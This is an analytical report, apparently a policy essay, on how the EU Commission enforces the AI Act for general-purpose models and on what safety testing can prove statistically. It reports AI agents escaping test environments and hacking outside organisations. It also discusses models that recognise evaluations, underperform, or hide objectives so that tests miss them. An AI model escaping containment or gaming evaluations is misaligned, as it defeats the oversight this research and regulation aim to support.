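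Comparing the new model with its predecessor was useful because the predecessor provided a standard that OpenAI had not created for this assessment. Under the Code, the same comparison would have prevented GPT-6.1 Astra from counting as similarly safe, because OpenAI knew that the model's propensities had worsened.

### Whether providers should set their own tiers

All of these decisions depend on tiers that the provider wrote. A provider could set a tier just above the level it expects its next model to reach, and this would satisfy the requirement to have one tier that the model has not reached.

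Stelling and colleagues studied how companies had used this freedom by assessing the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Two researchers each scored part of the criteria from 0 to 100%, and two others reviewed all the scores. Phrases such as "we may consider" received less credit than firm commitments.

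| Company | Governance | Reducing risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
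| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Best practice combined | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The last row combines the highest scores any company achieved on each criterion. A company that matched all of them would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices that others already use.

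The companies scored lowest on analysing risks, the group of criteria that includes setting thresholds. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for quantifying their thresholds, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". None defined the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. An outsider who knew a model's exact test scores often could not tell whether it had crossed the company's threshold.

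These scores do not measure compliance with the Code. Stelling and colleagues used a deliberately demanding standard and looked only at companies' public promises, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. They also gave credit for having a threshold even if it was too high. Most of the frameworks predate the Commission's enforcement powers, and Anthropic has since replaced the version they scored. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third.

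The study's examples of companies changing their frameworks are more worrying than the low scores. xAI's early draft contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities. Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it justify a release on the grounds that its model adds little risk beyond that of competitors' models. If several companies reason this way, each can relax its standards because the others have done so.

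There is still a reasonable case for letting providers propose the tiers. Nobody has an established method for deciding how much hacking ability is too much, and the best practices for analysing risk scored only 39% even when combined. A threshold written into law in 2025 might have been far too low or too high for the models of 2026. The provider also knows most about its model and about which tests can distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

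This supports letting providers write the first draft more than it supports leaving the final decision to them. The Code limits their freedom somewhat. Signatories must justify their tiers to the AI Office and record how and why they change their Frameworks, whereas Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened public commitments without a clear explanation. The Code also makes release depend on whether the model's risks are acceptable, so a provider that cited its competitors' conduct would have to explain why that conduct made its own model's risks acceptable.

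These limits work only if the AI Office reads the justifications critically and compares them across providers. Two providers with equally capable models could set their cyber tiers at different levels, and one might release its model with far weaker safeguards. Because the full Frameworks need not be public, the Office may be the only body outside the providers able to notice the difference.

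## How the Commission can examine a model itself

A provider writes its own Model Report, so the AI Office needs a way to check it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test the model, order changes and impose fines. These powers cover every provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not it signed the Code.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
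|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information | It needs them to assess compliance |
| Article 92 | Evaluate the model | The information is insufficient, or the aim is to investigate systemic risk |
| Article 93 | Request compliance, safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Article 101 | Impose a fine | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

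### Requests for information

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

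According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in providers that sign the Code, and that other providers should expect to receive more of these requests and to answer them in more detail.

### When the Commission may test a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation. In either case, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board.

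To check whether a provider complies with the Act, the Office may test the model only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. For example, an official who doubts the scores in a small provider's technical documentation must first ask for the test records. If the records settle the matter, the Commission has no ground to demand access to the model and rerun the tests. The Commission therefore can't use compliance testing for random spot checks.

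The Office may also test a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level. This ground applies only to models with systemic risk, but it does not require a gap in the provider's documents. For example, the Commission could test such a model's hacking abilities even if its Model Report were complete and persuasive.

The Commission may open an investigation of this kind after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, but it does not need one. Article 92 mentions the alert only as a particular example, although Christoph's summary of the law makes it sound like a requirement. Article 92 does not settle whether the Commission could use the results to prove that the provider had breached Article 55, and a provider facing a fine would have reason to argue that it could not.

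### What the provider may have to open up

Article 92 provides for access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

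The Commission must specify in a formal decision what access it wants, on what conditions and by when. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and it can include:

- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it;
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

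Employee-level access could make the results much more informative, because testers could use a version of the model with few safeguards, as in the tests the Code requires of providers. If the Commission had the weights and its decision allowed it, it could also fine-tune a copy to see whether a little extra training brings out a hidden ability. An outside auditor with an ordinary account could not run either kind of test.

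The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds. Speed could decide whether an evaluation is feasible. A test with 5,000 tasks and 100 attempts at each needs 500,000 runs, which would take about six days at one run per second but almost a year at one run per minute.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record the testers' activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. With logs, the provider could learn the questions and train the model on them, or work out which risk the Commission was investigating and prepare its defence. But providers also use logs to detect theft and misuse. An evaluation without them gives a few people unrecorded access to a model that may be able to attack well-protected systems, so the testers' security becomes more important.

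Providers may also have to share information in real time or close to it, by a method and for a period that the Commission chooses. An evaluation could therefore involve monitoring a model over time as well as testing it once.

### Who would do the testing

The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list or, without a call, from the scientific panel.

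When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider, any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months, and whether it has appointed the expert before. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate security. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not qualify.

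These rules could count against some of the most experienced evaluators. METR and Apollo Research, for example, have agreements to assess OpenAI's models from inside the company. The regulation requires the Commission to take such contracts into account but does not ban them. The Commission could therefore still appoint METR to test another company's model, but it would have to decide whether METR's experience outweighed doubts about its independence. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators who can assess frontier models as very thin, so applying the rules strictly could leave the Commission with few to choose from.

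The scientific panel is the most obvious alternative. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms, and most work in academia, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, monitoring models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

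The panel can also start part of the process. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority can issue an alert. A third of the members, or 20 people, can authorise a request for the Commission to obtain information from a provider.

The Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff before enforcement began. Over 40 of them, most with technical backgrounds, worked in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, which cites a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides additional support. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules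 and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists model testing among the subjects he will work on.

The size of two units matters more for enforcement than the total headcount. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other handles the risks of the most advanced models. Together they have 71 people, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Christoph cites a report in which the policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

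If the Commission fills every new post, the two units will have about 111 people, which is roughly 70% of that figure, and the Commission will have three years left to recruit the rest. This comparison makes the Commission look better staffed than it is, because the Office now supervises many AI systems as well as models.

The Commission may struggle to fill the posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes recruitment problems, but also reports that the Office has attracted some strong technical researchers, especially to the safety unit. An evaluation with full access to a model's weights would need such researchers and might occupy several of them for weeks. Less specialised staff can read the replies to information requests, so the Commission will probably do far more of that than testing.

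### Ordering a provider to act

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, after an evaluation the Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal and recall contains no such condition, so as worded, the Commission could order the more drastic measure with less evidence. It would still have to show that the order was necessary and appropriate, and a court might well doubt that if nobody had tested the model.

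The clause on compliance also omits Article 55, so if a provider failed to properly test a model with systemic risk, the Commission could fine the provider but could not use that clause to order better tests.

A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests a measure. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers safeguards during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation without a finding that they broke the rules. Settlement would be quicker than litigation, but other providers might never learn whether the original conduct was lawful.

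The Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, even before formal proceedings begin. It can do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another protected public interest, and it finds at first sight that the provider has broken the Act.

This is the closest the rules come to a power to stop a release, but the Commission can use it only when a provider appears to have broken the rules. The Commission could not use it against a provider that had followed every rule and still built a dangerous model.

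### Fines and reopened cases

The text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page sets a single maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Secondary accounts give other figures that are not in that text. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for ignoring information requests or refusing access to a model, and Transformer mentions fines of up to 7%.

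The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could face a fine of up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, while one with €20 billion could face up to €600 million. The actual fine must be proportionate, and the Commission must consider any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

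The same maximum fine applies to breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading information, ignoring a measure and refusing access for an evaluation. This is sensible because, if the maximum for refusing access were much smaller, a provider with something to hide could simply pay the fine to keep the testers out.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes, and can ask to see the evidence.

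The Commission normally has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. The five years restart each time it requests information or access, invites the provider to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings. The limit is ten years from the end of the breach, not counting time spent on court proceedings. If a breach ended in March 2027 and the Commission sent a request in March 2030, it would have until March 2035. Further requests could extend that to March 2037.

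If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case, but it can reopen it later. Reasons for reopening include broken commitments, ineffective measures, misleading information and a "significant change to the systemic risks" that the model poses in the EU. The regulation doesn't define a significant change, and the Commission would have to notice one before it could act.

### The first requests

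The Commission began by writing to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia in late August 2026 to ask about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). It did not name the companies. A Commission spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, and *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

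Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The Commission can still fine a company that does not comply, under Article 101. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. The list of recipients therefore does not show which companies worried the Commission most.

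By October, Virkkunen was describing the questions more precisely. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that they covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the Commission wanted to know whether companies run their models in environments the models can't escape.

During the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations. Both companies supplied documents voluntarily, then had to answer further questions. Constantin cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission also asked whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU.

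On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the investigations had not opened.

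No completed Article 92 evaluation of any model appears to be public. The companies' replies to the requests don't appear to be public either, so outsiders can't judge how much the Commission has learned from them. Four months is not long for this kind of enforcement. Christoph points out that the Commission opened cases against large online platforms within months of gaining similar powers under the Digital Services Act, but imposed no fines in the first year. Nobody yet knows whether a provider would give testers its weights and switch off its logs without challenging the demand in court.

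### Whether the Act covers testing before release

The two expected cases may depend on whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). This question affects every assessment before release.

Lawyers who doubt that Article 92 applies before a model is released can point to the definition of a general-purpose AI model. As reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, the definition excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If a model still in testing falls outside the definition, its developer does not yet owe the duties in Chapter V for that model, and the Commission could not demand access to it under Article 92.

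The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested another reading, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The wording of Article 55 helps this argument, because it requires providers to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. A duty to manage development risks would achieve little if it began only after development ended. But Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, so the Commission still has to show that the model meets that definition.

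The Commission might be able to examine a model by showing that it was already on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public. This matters for OpenAI because, according to its own technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the company's incident.

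The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) offers some support, because it treats a model as placed on the market if the provider builds it into its own system and makes that system available or puts it into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. However, this guidance relies on a recital, which cannot override the definition in the Act. A company could also argue that running a model in a test does not put a system into service.

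The Commission's broad definition of a single model may help it more. If an internal research model came from the same pre-training run as a product already sold in Europe, the Commission could argue that the two were one model, already on the market, and that the research exemption no longer applied. That argument would fail for a model from a new pre-training run if the company had not yet released anything from that run.

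If the courts accept the lawyers' reading, the exemption would prevent the Commission from using its power of access to examine a new model during testing. The model may be at its most dangerous then, because it has few safeguards and testers are trying to bring out its full abilities. The Commission could still ask about the tests after the model reached the market.

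## What a passed test shows

If a model passes every test run by a team with full access, how much that proves depends on how many tests the team ran, which requests it chose, how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities, and whether the model detected that it was being tested. These limits apply even if nobody changes the model afterwards.

### Failures too rare to appear

In the simplest case, the tests are independent, each one either passes or fails, and the requests are a random sample of those the model will receive in use. If the model fails at a rate p, the chance that n tests all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

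(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It became well known in medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no complications does not prove there is no risk (*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, 2026).

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0003. On a service that handles 1.2 billion requests a week, that allows up to 360,000 failures a week. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the tests cannot rule out 360,000. To bring the bound down to one failure a week, the provider would need 3.6 billion clean tests, equal to three weeks of the service's entire traffic. Some services are much busier. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of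 more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT.

Public safety benchmarks are much smaller than 10,000 prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a model with a given failure rate would complete a test set without failing. The columns for 520 and 2,100 prompts match the sizes of two existing test sets.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
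|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Existing benchmarks are therefore quite good at catching common failures. If a model gave harmful answers to 1% of such prompts, 520 prompts would almost certainly reveal it. But a tester should expect a clean result on the same prompts whether the model never gives harmful answers or gives them to 1 prompt in 10,000.

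Kaur also calculates how many tests a regulator would need to justify releasing a model. Suppose the regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the failure rate is equally likely to be at some worrying level or at half that level. If the worrying level is 1%, 915 tests without a failure are enough, but if it is 0.01%, the regulator needs 92,097.

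Real test sets usually contain less information than their size suggests, because many prompts share a template. If 10,000 prompts come in groups of 25, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The test set is then equivalent to roughly 2,900 independent prompts, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.0003 to about 0.001.

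### Asking again

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and comply the next time. If it complies with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it complies at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.001, a tester who tries the request once will almost certainly record a refusal, but over 1,000 attempts the chance of at least one compliance is 63%.

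In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. They took each model's most likely answer to each request, then sampled 10,000 more.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | After 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
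| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last four models look almost equally safe on one try, but after 10,000 tries, Llama-3.1-8B has answered about four times as many of the requests as Olmo-3-7B.

Another model graded the answers, and over so many tries even a very accurate grader will make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one harmless answer for 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the grader was more accurate than that, at least on refusals, but some of the increase may still come from grading errors.

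An attacker with a script might ask the same thing 10,000 times, though few ordinary users will. A provider can make this harder by suspending accounts that keep trying.

Randomness also affects ordinary test results. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran the same prompts 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B and found that a single run disagreed with the majority result for about 7.5% of prompts.

### Estimating rates that plain testing cannot reach

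Some failures are too rare to find by repeating tests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers plain sampling infeasible for rates between 10^-5 and 10^-9. At 10^-9, the rule of three would require three billion tests without a failure.

Angell and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which they make by adjusting its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They then correct for the adjustment, so if the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain testing, and could estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

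Liu and colleagues' method needs no second model. It has the original model write many answers at once, pausing at intervals to copy the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure and drop some of the others. It adjusts the weight of each answer so that the final estimate is right on average. Misjudging which answers are likely to fail makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

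Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights, and Liu and colleagues use the model's internal activations to guide their sampling. An outside tester with an ordinary account therefore could not use either method in its original form.

These methods estimate how often a model fails on a particular request, but the estimate may not hold if the wording changes slightly. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers went from about one in a million to 19%.

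### Forecasting from small samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small set of test requests to try to predict how bad the worst request would be in a large deployment. They measured the probability that the model would produce the harmful behaviour for each test request, then extended the trend in the ten highest probabilities.

The trend is a power law in −ln p, where p is the probability for the worst request in a sample of a given size. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a probability of 0.03%, so that −ln p is about 8, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1.8%, so that −ln p is about 4. The tenfold increase in requests has halved −ln p. If each further tenfold increase does the same, −ln p falls to 2 for the worst request in 10,000 and 1 for the worst in 100,000, which gives forecast probabilities of 14% and 37%. A developer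 who had tested 1,000 requests and seen nothing above 2% would learn that a deployment with 100,000 requests would probably include one that works more than a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The average error was about fiftyfold, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

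In most of these experiments, the harmful behaviour was one specific sentence, because its probability takes little compute to calculate. Angell and colleagues later estimated the probability of any harmful answer instead. They used 30% of 7,725 rephrased requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70% fairly accurately.

A forecast like this is much more useful than a report that no failures occurred. But Jones and colleagues forecast failures for at most about a thousand times as many requests as they sampled, and a real service may handle millions of times as many as its developer tested. They also assumed that the test requests and the later requests came from the same source.

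### Whether the tests resemble real use

All the calculations so far rely on some version of that assumption. Without it, as Kaur points out, a clean test sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use. A model could fail on every request in Welsh, and a test set in English would not reveal it.

Kaur compared two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user requests. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. These benchmarks are meant to resemble attacks rather than everyday use, so the difference is weaker evidence against them than it seems. No large public collection of real attacks exists to compare them with.

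Even a perfect sample of last month's traffic would not account for deliberate misuse. Suppose one request in a million gets past the safeguards. Ordinary users will rarely send such a request, but an attacker who finds one can use it every time and publish it for others, so the failure rate in use could rise sharply without any change to the model. A random sample can't represent this because attackers choose requests that work. Jones and colleagues therefore limit their forecasts to attackers who do not adapt to the model.

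Expert attacks on the model are better evidence here, because the expert also looks for whatever works. But there are fewer of these attacks than there seem to be. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has carried out one attack, which Kaur says should count as one test.

### A low score as a lower bound

A model that completes 42% of a set of hacking tasks might complete more with better tools, clearer instructions or more time. A test of ability therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but a safety claim usually needs an upper bound. The Code of Practice requires thorough elicitation for this reason, though nobody can prove that they have found the best method.

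Testers can find out how well a method brings out an ability by trying it on a model known to have that ability. Kaur recommends this check, which is called a positive control. Suppose a team of experts succeeds in 90% of its attempts with dangerous models and 10% with acceptable ones. If the team then fails once with a new model, the odds that the model is acceptable improve by a factor of nine, because an attempt fails 90% of the time with an acceptable model and 10% of the time with a dangerous one. In Kaur's example, a fixed benchmark looking for failures at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence.

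If the team also succeeded with 85% of acceptable models, its failure would improve the odds that a model is acceptable by a factor of only 1.5. A high success rate therefore doesn't prove that a test is good. According to Kaur, developers routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none report the resulting success rates. Without those rates, a reader can't tell whether experts' failure to get a dangerous result is reassuring.

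Evaluators who rely on a positive control also assume that the new model responds to the method as the control did. That assumption is wrong if the new model detects that it is being tested and performs below its ability.

### When the model recognises the test

Researchers measure evaluation awareness mainly by asking the model whether a conversation is a test, reading its written reasoning for signs that it suspects one, or looking for a corresponding pattern in its internal activations.

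In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked directly whether each came from a test. They scored the results by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. These scores can also understate the models' awareness. A fixed set of questions that earlier researchers chose for one model lowered the measured awareness of others by up to 0.08.

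The models also suspected that real conversations were tests. In a separate comparison of real coding sessions, Li and colleagues found average suspicion scores between 0.41 and 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on which company's model had written the replies. This is slightly reassuring, since a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would also behave well in some real conversations.

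A model's written reasoning gives a less complete picture of whether it recognises a test. During Claude Sonnet 4.5's training, the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80%, according to Anthropic's system card (a published report on a model's testing), cited by Li and colleagues. Open models seem to mention it much less. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of the answers from each of six open models. Yet a simple classifier using each model's activations could partly separate tests from ordinary conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer for every model. The classifier's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test in its answer.

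A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is therefore poor evidence that it has not recognised the test. The classifier may also have detected differences in style between benchmark questions and everyday chat, and the model need not have concluded anything from them.

Rates of test awareness from different studies are hard to compare because the graders follow different rules. Heidari and colleagues told their grader to choose the lower category when in doubt. *Value Leakage* (2026) instructs its grader to flag possible awareness rather than risk missing it, and to count a remark about being in a sandbox.

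Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities. However, Li and colleagues report that Anthropic changed the safety-relevant behaviour of its models by adjusting the activations linked to awareness, as described in the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. What a model writes about being tested may have little effect on its behaviour, even if the underlying recognition has a large one.

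If a model recognises when it is being tested, its results could be a much poorer guide to its behaviour in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations, recognises 90% of tests, and behaves perfectly in those. It will then misbehave in only 0.1% of tests, and a run of 1,000 has a 37% chance of finding no misbehaviour. If it recognises every test, running more will not reveal the misbehaviour. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour if a model behaves badly in a simulation because it has worked out that nobody will be harmed.

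Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic document reporting that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. The decision was sensible, but it creates an awkward incentive, because the evaluator might have assessed a model that recognised the tests just as often but didn't mention it.

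### Whether behaviour can verify safety

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) generalise this problem in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Laws and codes increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control and lacks catastrophic abilities, but testing shows only what a model does. A model that hides a property throughout testing produces the same results as one that never had it, so the results can't establish that the property is absent.

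The paper considers testing sufficient for measuring bias and robustness and for proving that a model has an ability, but objects to using it to prove that hidden objectives or deception are absent. Its survey of 21 laws, codes and other frameworks classes both Article 55 and the Code as "partially satisfiable", meaning that independent testers with better access could check some of what the two require.

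The argument holds for a model that hides its objective perfectly, but it is much weaker for one that sometimes reveals it. If a model revealed a hidden objective in one test in 1,000, the chance of 10,000 independent clean tests would be about 1 in 22,000, so a clean record would be very strong evidence against a hidden objective of this kind. How much a clean record proves depends on how consistently a model could hide its objective, which nobody knows for the most capable models. That uncertainty is a good reason not to call the property verified, but the tests still have value.

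The argument also sets a stricter standard than Article 55, which requires providers to evaluate their models and assess and mitigate systemic risks. Providers can do all of that without proving that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu recognise that satisfying a law is different from verifying the underlying claim. Their clearest example from the AI Act is the rule that human overseers must be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but that rule applies to high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models.

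Part of their case concerns access, which has changed since they wrote in May 2026. They rated each framework by the access outside testers then had through voluntary agreements. Since August, the Commission has had a legal way to obtain the kind of internal evidence they want, at least once a model is on the market, though it has not yet publicly used it.

### What can restore some confidence

Inspecting a model's internals could reveal what its behaviour does not show. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study in which simple classifiers used a model's activations to detect 95–99% of deceptive answers, while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. When deception is rare, even a 1% error rate produces mostly false alarms. Among a million answers of which 100 were deceptive, the classifier would catch at least 95 and wrongly flag about 10,000. That would still greatly help an auditor, who could read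 about 10,000 answers instead of a million. However, the researchers already knew which answers were deceptive, and nobody has that information about a new model's hidden objectives.

Seth and Sankarapu would therefore combine three kinds of internal evidence for a specific claim, such as that a model refuses to help with biological weapons:

- a classifier that detects from the activations when a request is of that kind;
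- an experiment that disables the parts of the model thought to produce the refusal, to check that it then stops refusing;
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to check that this training produced the mechanism.

Agreement among the three would be more convincing than any one alone. But the last two are not yet practical on the largest models in a secure environment, and a provider could train its model to pass the classifier. Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is the risk of replacing one weak form of assurance with another. If a trial fails to produce reliable results, they think governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

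A model's written reasoning can also help reveal underperformance. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied 2,419 answers in which prompts had led models to underperform. In 99.3% of them, the model discussed the evaluation in its reasoning, and replacing that reasoning with a normal version restored the correct answer. The result is little evidence about a model that underperforms without such prompts and does not write down its reasons.

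Varied tests restore confidence because one weakness in the testing is less likely to affect every result. Emmerson and colleagues found a gap between average and worst-case scores, which shows that a model can handle one version of a request safely and another badly. Testers can also take real conversations, remove the last reply and have the model being tested write a new one. This makes the test closer to real use and probably harder to recognise, though Li and colleagues found that the style of the model that wrote the original replies still affected the results. Varied tests also help less if the model recognises them all from the same clue.

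Safety margins are useful when the provider can estimate the size of the error. After 10,000 clean tests, a cautious provider would plan for a failure rate of 0.0003 instead of zero. It can also allow for under-elicitation if it knows how much its earlier models' scores rose when they were tested with better methods. It cannot adjust for a hidden objective in the same way, because adding points to a score does not account for a model behaving differently after the test.

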